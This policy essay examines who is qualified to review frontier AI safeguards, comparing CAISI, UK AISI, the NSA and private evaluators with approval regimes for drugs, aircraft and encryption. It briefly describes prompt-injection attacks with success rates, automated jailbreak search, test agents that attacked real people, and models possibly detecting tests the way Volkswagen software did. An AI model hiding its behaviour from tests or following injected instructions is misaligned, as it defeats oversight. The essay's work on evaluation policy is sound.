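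Reviewers should start by testing what the model can do with all its safeguards removed. Before testing, they should also train it further on dangerous material, because an attacker could do the same. This training is also a good way to check the claim, which some developers may make, that the model lacks dangerous knowledge because they removed such material from its original training data. If a few days of further training bring the ability back, the removal offers little protection. Reviewers can then compare the model's abilities with those of open models already in circulation, since publishing another model with the same abilities adds less risk than publishing the first.

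They can also examine how the model behaves when an honest company hosts it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says such a company wants a model with "reasonable alignment built in". In Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the models were processing. Within 15 attempts, they compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Better resistance to these attacks would protect the company and its customers from outsiders, but it would not stop a user who downloads the model to cause harm.

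The decision to publish the model's weights is the only one that affects that user. Before publishing, a developer can offer the model through its own servers for a few months with safeguards on and watch how people try to misuse it. After publication, nobody can restrict the model to vetted users, and a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

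## Who is qualified to review a safeguard

A reviewer who retests a repaired classifier has to come up with attacks that the developer hasn't blocked, and few people can do this well. Reviewers need machine-learning and security skills, because a deployed model sits among several other AI systems that can each stop an attack. They also need to understand the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. If a jailbroken model writes a protocol for growing a virus and gets one temperature wrong, a biologist may see that the error makes the protocol useless, while a programmer might record a serious failure.

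Some tests draw on classified knowledge of weapons or foreign hacking groups, so part of the team needs security clearances. Many machine-learning researchers in the United States can't fill those roles because they are foreign nationals, who generally can't get a clearance. The team also needs computing power. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, and repeating it would cost a reviewer about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour.

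The reviewer must also be free to report a bad result, even though the developer wants to launch on time and politicians may want a particular company to do well or badly. No existing body meets all of these requirements, and some of the requirements conflict.

### The people with the skills come from the companies

People learn to build or break classifiers best at companies that run them, and those companies pay much more than governments do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit people who can test models, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants experts to serve "tours of duty" in government. They would bring up-to-date skills, but a tester on a short tour may be examining the safeguards of a future employer.

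Such moves are common because the field is small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives companies' incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised the project, is now at OpenAI.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's sources said that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection beforehand. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to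 Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

Ball, who had previously advised the Trump administration on AI, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. Giving up shares is the usual remedy for a financial conflict of interest. If officials still worried about loyalty to a former employer, they could have barred Burns from decisions about Anthropic's models. This would have addressed the conflict directly, though it would have been awkward because those models were among the government's main concerns. Removing him made CAISI look more subject to political influence and did not clearly reduce the industry's influence over it. It probably also discouraged other company researchers from applying.

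His replacement, Chris Fall, was a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios on July 20 that Fall had resigned after three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

Britain treats experience at AI companies as a qualification. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026, the government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She can take the institute's findings to the top of government, but she also advises the politicians whom an unwelcome finding might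 embarrass.

### CAISI

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding per year | $10 million | £66 million |
| Extra money | $10 million loan, spread over two years | £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total | Over 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Public reports on models | Halted in June 2026, with at least one exception | Continuing |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

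CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes half of the loan and puts this year's total at about $15 million. UK AISI has almost six times that amount. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. One automated search on the scale of OpenAI's would cost about a tenth of CAISI's regular yearly budget.

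The quality of CAISI's staff is less of a problem. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. But the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found less or its findings stayed secret, because it has mostly stopped publishing.

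Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, reports that in early June National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop issuing model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI kept testing internally. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

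The public has lost a way to check what officials say about test results. In September 2025, an earlier CAISI report compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". Publishing the report didn't keep politics out, but readers could at least compare his summary with the figures.

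In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), sent to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, Senator Ted Budd asks that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI has used its reports to warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The halt has not been total, since UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But for American models, the public still depends largely on what developers choose to repeat.

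Officials have a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak that nobody has fixed. That reason doesn't apply to how many hours testers spent, which version they tested, or whether a fix held up against a second attack, because these details would be of little use to a criminal.

CAISI's position within the government is also changing. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the change could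 bring the centre more attention and money.

CAISI needs more influence. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June recall, but the results had little effect on the decision. The following month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, without naming CAISI as a participant, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Working closer to the president's advisers might give CAISI more influence, but it would also make it harder for staff to report a result those advisers didn't want.

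A House bill would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The bill would make CAISI harder to dismantle, but companies and other agencies would not have to act on its results.

### UK AISI

UK AISI is the strongest government reviewer of safeguards in skill and resources. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and released its testing platform, Inspect, as open-source software, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing infrastructure, and its research leaders have run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It can also pay more than the rest of the civil service. The £120 million that ministers announced in October will widen its lead (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding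 to guard against AI risks*).

UK AISI's main weakness is that it depends on companies' goodwill. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, praised UK AISI's technical ability but found it disconnected from regulatory action. The institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). UK AISI also has to prove that it can run dangerous tests safely, after agents in one of its exercises attacked real people and organisations in July.

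The British government has other dealings with the companies that UK AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits and model access for a new government biosecurity programme, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). UK AISI doesn't run that programme, and there is no sign that the deal has affected its tests. But ministers who want more such deals have reason to avoid upsetting either company.

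### The National Security Agency

The NSA has staff with security clearances, secure computers and detailed knowledge of how foreign governments break into networks. It is probably better able than any civilian body to judge whether an exploit from a jailbroken model would work against a well-defended target. But its known role in the June order covers only models' hacking ability, not their safeguards, and it is less obviously qualified to judge biological misuse.

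The main objection is that the NSA helps set the standard and then applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentrates authority and leaves no outside experts to catch mistakes. If a configuration error in the classified benchmark made a model look much worse at hacking than it is, the model would fall below the threshold and skip the review, and only a small group of officials could notice.

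The Treasury, CISA and other officials also have a say, but this is still one part of the government checking another. Budd notes that the director decides when to share assessments with developers, so a company might not see the result it wanted to dispute.

A developer might also worry that the NSA, which breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its intelligence work, could have its own uses for a new jailbreak or for the software flaws that a jailbroken model finds. Before submitting a safeguard, the developer would want a written commitment that the agency will report every bypass promptly.

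### The EU AI Office and the German institute

Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the EU AI Office can demand access to a model, and it can appoint outside experts instead of hiring a specialist in every field. But a company may be reluctant to volunteer a list of known weaknesses that the office could use as evidence in an enforcement case. CAISI and UK AISI could not fine the companies whose safeguards they tested in 2025, and those companies provided much of what made the tests useful, such as weekly meetings and details of the safeguards' design.

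Germany's new AI Security Institute already faces a version of this problem. The country's National Security Council decided to create it on June 8, 2026. For now it is a "virtual" institute that draws on two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. The Federal Network Agency also helps enforce the AI Act in Germany. LawAI (2026), a research organisation, warns that the agency could in theory use information a developer shared voluntarily to ask the European Commission for enforcement action. LawAI suggests that the institute give the two authorities only general findings that don't identify a developer.

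The German government also has to decide what the institute will test, so developers can't yet be sure which safeguards it would review. The council's decision seems to focus on cybersecurity, while outside proposals would add biological, chemical and nuclear risks and loss of control over AI. Proposed budgets start at €60 million a year, close to UK AISI's regular funding, but ordinary German public-sector pay is far below what companies offer. LawAI recommends setting up the institute as a state-owned limited company, which could pay more if parliament passed a law allowing it.

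A national institute could still add something the AI Office does not, because the office considers risks to the EU market as a whole, while national security remains each member state's responsibility.

### Private evaluators and auditors

Private organisations already do much of the testing. Many specialise, which reduces the need to find biologists, hackers and machine-learning researchers for one team. For example, SecureBio tests biological safeguards, METR focuses on what models can do autonomously, and Apollo Research focuses on deception.

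Some evaluators are businesses that charge for their work, and others are nonprofits that rely on donations. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from developers needs them to provide access to their models. According to the Associated Press, developers can limit that access or drop an evaluator altogether. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may therefore lose its chance to test the next model. Readers cannot easily tell whether this risk has led an evaluator to soften its findings.

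The September accord leaves this arrangement in place, since each signatory hires its own auditor by December 31, and it sets no qualifications for auditors. A company can obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but this covers the company's procedures and provides little evidence of whether its classifiers withstand attack. The United States appears to have no accreditation specifically for testing safeguards.

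Developers could reduce the conflict without waiting for a law. They could sign multi-year contracts that let the evaluator publish its conclusions without permission. Better still, several developers could pay into a common fund and let an agency assign the evaluators.

### Proposals to fill the gap

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors under the June order. The government funds these centres, and universities or nonprofits run them. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

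These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in cybersecurity. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The proposal's greatest strength is this combination, because few other organisations have both security clearances and financial independence from the industry.

However, the centres depend on the government, and some already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. An assessor that relies on the Defense Department for contracts may be slow to tell national security officials that they are wrong. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, which matters when the whole review lasts 30 days. The proposal also concerns hacking ability, so to review safeguards, the centres would need to recruit people experienced in jailbreaking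 from the same small pool.

Another approach is to license private auditors. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license and oversee organisations that audit AI companies. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This would ease the government's shortage of testers, since CAISI would need only enough experts to judge the auditors. But if companies could choose among licensed auditors, the most lenient one might win the most business.

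*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that opt in. As an incentive, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball would have these bodies oversee whole companies, because developers change models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. This approach suits safeguards well, since developers often update classifiers between model releases.

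The drawback is that victims could lose their main claim when a certified safeguard fails. If criminals used a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might be unable to sue the developer, and the criminals might be impossible to find. The threat of such lawsuits also gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards, and a certificate from a lenient body would remove that reason. Ball includes measures to prevent a race to the bottom among the certifying bodies, but they would have to work very well to justify removing the threat of lawsuits.

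Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-led body similar to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Because the companies would fund it, such a body could afford good testers, but it would also need strong government supervision before the public could trust its verdicts.

Governments could also accredit testing laboratories, as NIST already does for those that test cryptographic products. An accrediting body would check a laboratory's staff, methods and security. It might give the laboratory a model with weaknesses planted in its safeguards and count how many the laboratory finds. Several accredited laboratories could then work in parallel, and a second one could repeat a disputed test. But accreditation works best when there is agreement on what to measure, and there is none yet on how strong a safeguard must be. A laboratory could also follow an approved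 method perfectly and still miss a recently invented attack. Accreditation would therefore be more useful for repeatable tests, such as fixed sets of harmful requests, than for expert red-teaming.

### A checklist for judging a reviewer

Because no candidate has every qualification, a developer or an official may need to combine several. For example, UK AISI or a private red team could attack the safeguards while cleared specialists judged the most sensitive answers. These questions apply to each reviewer:

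1. Has the team broken a comparable safeguard before? If it hasn't, its failure to break this one means little.
2. Who on the team can tell whether an extracted answer would really help someone cause harm?
3. Does the reviewer have enough time and computing power, and can the developer cut off either?
4. Who chose the reviewer, who pays it, and could it lose future work over a bad result?
5. Do any of the testers own shares in the developer or one of its rivals, or have a job offer from either?
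6. Can a politician remove the reviewer's head, or delay or rewrite its findings?
7. If the reviewer helped set the standard, who outside the organisation can check how it applies it?
8. What will the reviewer publish, and does it need anyone's permission?
9. Can it keep jailbreaks secret until the developer fixes them, and keep its own test agents under control?

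## What approval regimes in other industries show

For decades, American regulators in other industries have overseen products that the seller's own employees understand best, and have done so in different ways. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A carmaker declares that its own cars meet the safety standards, and the government checks some of them later.

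| Regime | What the maker must show | Who tests | Time before sale | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and medical devices | Safety and effectiveness, or similarity to a device already on sale | The maker; the FDA reviews the evidence | About 140 days for a similar device, 300 for a new high-risk one | New review of significant changes, unless an agreed plan covers them |
| Aircraft | That the design meets safety rules | The maker, whose staff also do many of the official checks | About five years for the Boeing 737 MAX | Approval of the changed design |
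| Cryptographic modules | That the module meets a technical standard | An accredited private laboratory; government validates the result | About a year in 2025 | The certificate covers only the tested version until the maker updates it |
| Encryption exports | How the product's encryption works | Government reviews documents | 30 days, if the product still needs review | New review only if the encryption itself changes |
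| Cars | That each vehicle meets safety standards | The maker; government tests samples after sale | None | The maker certifies again |

### Medicines and medical devices

A drug company has to run trials on patients and convince the FDA that its drug is safe and works. The FDA examines the company's data, normally without repeating the trials, and aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application.

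The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide shows why the burden of proof matters. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety evidence for the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The law then let a drug go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and she never had to prove that thalidomide was dangerous. By late 1961 doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval.

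Medical devices have a hard review route and an easier one. A new high-risk device usually needs clinical evidence and a full premarket approval. For most other devices that need review, the company files a "510(k)" arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one legally on sale. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* counts 4,151 of these filings in the 2025 fiscal year, against 90 full applications and major supplements. The 510(k)s filed in fiscal 2024 took 139 days on average, 15 more than the goal, and the full applications from 2023 took 302 days, 12 more than the goal.

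The FDA accounts for only about half of the time a medical device spends in 510(k) review. According to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), decisions on 510(k)s from fiscal 2025 took 141 days on average, and the agency spent 66 of those days waiting for the company. Of the devices it decided on, the FDA found 95.8% substantially equivalent to legally marketed ones, which cleared them for sale. That rate makes the review look easier than it is, because it leaves out the applications that dropped out before a decision, about a tenth of those accepted.

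Under the easier 510(k) route, a device can reach patients without thorough testing because it resembles an earlier device, which may itself have been cleared for resembling another. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached the American market this way in 2005 without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide, because too many were failing. The following year the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) route. A safeguard reviewer who compared each classifier only with the previous version could likewise approve one that nobody had tested thoroughly.

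#### Change plans agreed in advance

A company that significantly changes an approved high-risk device normally files a supplement for the FDA to review. This is awkward for software that improves through retraining. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024.

A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application to the FDA for a medical device. The plan describes the updates the company expects to make, how it will train and test each one, and what results each must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the company must follow the plan exactly. It needs a new submission for any change that the plan doesn't include or that doesn't meet the plan's criteria.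 FDA officials noted in a webinar that the law allows such plans for every type of device. The agency published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided the software still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The company could then release ten such updates a year, but would have to go back to the FDA before marketing the software for tumours.

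### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it. It has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. Before the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work under the supervision of a few dozen FAA staff.

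Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a changed version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. The new plane had software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speeds, but several FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. The FAA approved the plane in 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

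Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of the respondents who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who does the checks, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Ending delegation would have required the FAA to hire a large share of the industry's specialists.

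CAISI has even fewer staff relative to the work, so a large programme of safeguard reviews would probably have to rely on developers' employees for routine tests. The MAX case suggests that the agency should review the unfamiliar and most dangerous parts itself and insist on being told about every later change. Relaxing a classifier after the red team has finished would be uncomfortably similar to Boeing's changes to MCAS after the initial safety review.

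### Cryptographic modules

Encryption is in some ways the closest comparison, because attackers study it as they do AI safeguards. US federal agencies have to buy encryption that meets a government standard called FIPS 140. Accredited private laboratories test the "cryptographic module", the part of a product that does the encrypting, against this standard. A joint American and Canadian government programme checks the laboratories' work and issues a certificate, usually for five years.

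The private laboratories did not remove the government bottleneck. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025) counted 23 laboratories in October 2025 but only about 15 people in the government programme. Testing took two to four months, but even a simple module typically needed about a year, mostly because of the queue. One Amazon module waited almost 11 months for an initial review that took 25 days (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*).

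OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, shows how a certificate can arrive too late. The project started validating version 3.1.2 in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). Ordinary support for the 3.1 series ended within days of that, though the project still supports the certified module and lets customers use it with newer versions of the library.

Certification also makes flaws harder to fix. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists five flaws disclosed since version 3.1.2 came out that affect its certified modules. The project offers a workaround for each. For one flaw in digital signatures, the workaround is to avoid using the module for these signatures where an attacker could be running code in the same data centre. Customers who must use certified software may therefore have to keep code with a known flaw even though a corrected version is freely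 available.

The queue has since shrunk. In February 2024, when only 19 modules had passed under the current version of the standard, the programme decided to issue provisional certificates, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. These lasted two years instead of five because reviewers had examined the modules less rigorously (atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) calls this "reduced assurance"). Lawlor found that the provisional certificates did little to shorten the wait. The programme then planned narrower reviews of simple modules, and NIST is automating part of the process this year. On November 30, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules, and only 13 of the 172 it named were waiting for a review to begin. Long queues therefore aren't inevitable, but this one took years to clear, and the government accepted weaker checks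 for part of that time.

### Encryption exports

Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The rule applied to academic work as well as products. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the case of Daniel Bernstein, who argued that the rule prevented him from publishing or teaching an encryption algorithm he had written.

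The government relaxed the controls in steps. It moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, and from January 2000 companies could export most products after a single technical review. Today the makers of most mass-market products classify the encryption themselves. For more sensitive products, a company still sends technical details to the Commerce Department and the NSA. It can generally start exporting after 30 days if the government hasn't objected, although officials can pause the waiting period to ask for more information. A patch doesn't need another review unless it changes what the encryption does.

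This is the nearest precedent for the June order, since it also involves the NSA, a 30-day period and a product that worries officials because it works too well. Unlike the published terms of the order, it includes a rule for what happens on day 31. De Mooy's proposal to let developers release a model when the 30 days expire would add such a rule to the order. The thalidomide case shows why reviewers would also need the power to declare a submission incomplete. Otherwise a developer could submit a model without its final classifiers and wait out the 30 days.

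Because of the old controls, many American companies in the 1990s sold foreign customers a deliberately weak version of their encryption, and software continued to support it long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attack known as FREAK could make many modern browsers and websites use the weak version. Strong encryption had also spread abroad despite the controls. Both problems are relevant to export controls on AI models like those the Commerce Department imposed on Fable 5.

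### Cars

American carmakers have certified their own vehicles since the 1960s. Federal standards set measurable requirements, such as limits on the forces on a dummy in a crash at a given speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys new cars from dealers and tests some of them. A maker that discovers a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it must first give its reasons and let the company respond. The United States has roughly 1,000 recalls a year, covering tens of millions of vehicles and pieces of equipment.

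Carmakers can sell new cars without waiting for a regulator's approval, but defects can stay on the road for years. Some General Motors employees knew about problems with an ignition switch roughly a decade before the company began recalling cars in 2014. The switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and a compensation fund linked it to 124 deaths. The US regulator, NHTSA, had looked at the crash data in 2007 and decided against a formal investigation.

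Software has made recalls much faster. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings in its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and sent the fix over the internet. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix worked, because updated cars were still crashing. If an AI developer patches a jailbreak within a day, its regulator will likewise need to find out whether the patch works.

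### What could transfer to safeguards

Accredited laboratories could take over some safeguard testing, but if CAISI accredited 20 of them without hiring more staff to check their reports, it would probably create a backlog like the one in FIPS validation.

Device makers pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, under a law that Congress renews every five years. In return, the agency commits to review times and publishes how often it meets them. AI developers could fund CAISI the same way without being able to choose their tester or withdraw its funding after a bad result. CAISI might still give too much weight to the companies' wish for speed, which is a common complaint about the FDA's fees.

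Change plans suit classifiers well, with one adjustment. A device maker can usually describe its future updates, but an AI developer can't describe how it will respond to a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet. The plan would have to specify the test that an update must pass, rather than the update itself. For example, it could permit any retraining if, out of 1,000 dangerous requests held by the agency, the new classifier allows no more than five that the old one blocked, and if it blocks no more than 1% of harmless requests. A change to what the safeguard is supposed to block would fall outside the plan, so Anthropic's decision in September to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities would have needed a new review. Its August update to the biology classifier might have qualified, but only if Anthropic had shown how many dangerous requests the new version missed.

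A recall power could work better for AI than it does for cars. Many car owners never bring their vehicles in for repair, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every customer at once. A recall would achieve almost nothing for a model whose weights have been published. The law would need to define a defect, require the government to give reasons and give the company a chance to answer. The government gave Anthropic little of this in June.

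Regulators should also copy NHTSA's practice of buying the cars it tests from ordinary dealers. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. After a launch, an agency could open ordinary customer accounts and repeat the attacks that had worked before launch, without telling the developer which accounts were its own. This would catch a late change to a classifier and might also reduce the chance that a model detects the test.

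### Where the comparison breaks down

The hazard in a car crash test stays the same from one test to the next, but people who attack AI safeguards learn from earlier attempts and share what works. FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, deals with intelligent attackers partly by requiring approved algorithms that cryptographers have studied in public for years. A laboratory can then check that a module uses an approved algorithm correctly. AI safeguards have no equivalent list of approved classifiers, because developers keep their classifiers secret and retrain them often.

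AI models also change quickly compared with the time medical device review takes, and classifiers change even faster. The FDA takes an average of 141 days to decide on a 510(k), the application used to clear many medical devices. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, opened GPT-5.6 to a small group in June and released GPT-6 Astra in September. If the company had submitted GPT-5.5 for a review of that length on the day it was ready, the decision would have come when Astra was almost finished.

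The hardest difference to overcome is that AI regulators would have more trouble finding out when they were wrong. The FAA can count crashes, and the FDA can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. A jailbreak is not itself an injury, and a criminal who uses one successfully has good reason to hide it. The worst misuse should also be very rare. Suppose a government will accept one catastrophe per century, but the safeguards it has approved actually allow one every 20 years on average. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95% at the acceptable rate and 78% at the actual rate, so five such years would be very weak evidence that the approvals had been sound.

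### The case for and against approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), define approval regulation as a licence to sell that depends on completing a required minimum of experiments. Salvador wants governments to seriously consider it for frontier AI, but his report recommends building up the foundations first, which implies that no agency could do the job well today.

Governments usually regulate after a catastrophe. The FAA, for example, was created after a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher give the main argument for acting earlier with AI, which is that a very capable system acting against human interests might leave no opportunity to learn from the first disaster. They propose that developers make a safety case before development starts and that the regulator be involved at each later stage, as the FDA is with drugs.

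The argument for approval before release is much stronger when the harm can't be undone. If a jailbreak helps someone write a minor piece of malware, the developer can patch the jailbreak and the victim can recover, so the power to order a recall may be enough. But a recall can't undo a pandemic or retrieve model weights that have been published.

Critics doubt that an agency could judge the product or keep up with it. Carpenter and Ezell find that AI fits the FDA model poorly in several ways. The regulated product is hard to define when many companies contribute to it, and the possible harms are so uncertain that experts can't put reliable odds on them. Carpenter and Ezell hope that better tests and experience with lighter forms of regulation will reduce these problems.

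Ball argues that a central regulator is the wrong tool for both practical and political reasons. Rules that define a frontier model by a technical threshold become outdated. Some early thresholds missed reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. A fixed threshold also covers more small companies over time, as models that were once at the frontier become ordinary. The classified hacking benchmark in the June order avoids the first problem by measuring ability directly, but officials would have to keep raising the threshold to avoid the second.

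Mark and Scher partly agree with the critics about speed. They expect an AI regulator to need flexibility that earlier approval regimes lacked, and they consider slow agency rulemaking the largest obstacle to their own proposal. The records of the FDA and FIPS 140 support that worry. They also show that some delay comes from understaffing or from companies responding slowly, and a government can do something about both.

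The critics' best point is that approval of any one classifier would soon be out of date. An agency could more plausibly approve how a company tests, monitors and repairs its safeguards, much as the FAA approves an aircraft's factory as well as its design. The agency would still need to attack the product regularly, because good procedures don't guarantee a strong safeguard.

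## Should submission be voluntary or mandatory?

A law could require developers to let government experts attack their safeguards before release. It could also forbid release until those experts approve. People often argue for or against both requirements together, but the first is much easier to justify because testers can already find weaknesses, while nobody has agreed on how strong a safeguard must be before a model is released.

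### The case for voluntary submission

The parties to a voluntary agreement can change it quickly. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and UK AISI altered their tests as they went. If a regulation had fixed the test setup, amending it could have taken longer than the classifier stayed in use. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of a statute, but a legislature can still require submission and leave the methods to an agency. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow law of this kind that would delegate technical decisions.

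Companies may also be more open with testers who can't fine them. The Tony Blair Institute opposes making UK AISI a regulator because this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body.

One remedy is to separate the tester from the enforcer. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Anonymity would be harder to preserve with AI safeguards, because a regulator could easily guess whose classifier a report described. The law would have to specify which findings the tester passes on to the enforcer, such as a universal jailbreak that the developer refuses to fix.

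The science of testing safeguards is also young, and a pass mark set now would probably be wrong. The Carnegie report Ziosi co-wrote on California's law describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. Voluntary testing lets evaluators drop a bad method without asking a legislature. But evaluators need access to many models to improve their methods. Mandatory submission would give them more access, and the law could require testing without setting a pass mark.

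The last argument against mandatory submission is that it could give false reassurance. If a developer needs permission to release a model, customers may take that permission as proof the model is safe, and the developer may use it as a defence in court. UK AISI has, with good reason, declined to certify models. The current American arrangement also has this problem, since Commerce Secretary Lutnick said his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5. A statute could reduce the problem by having the agency report its findings instead of a verdict, and by stating that a completed test is no defence to a lawsuit.

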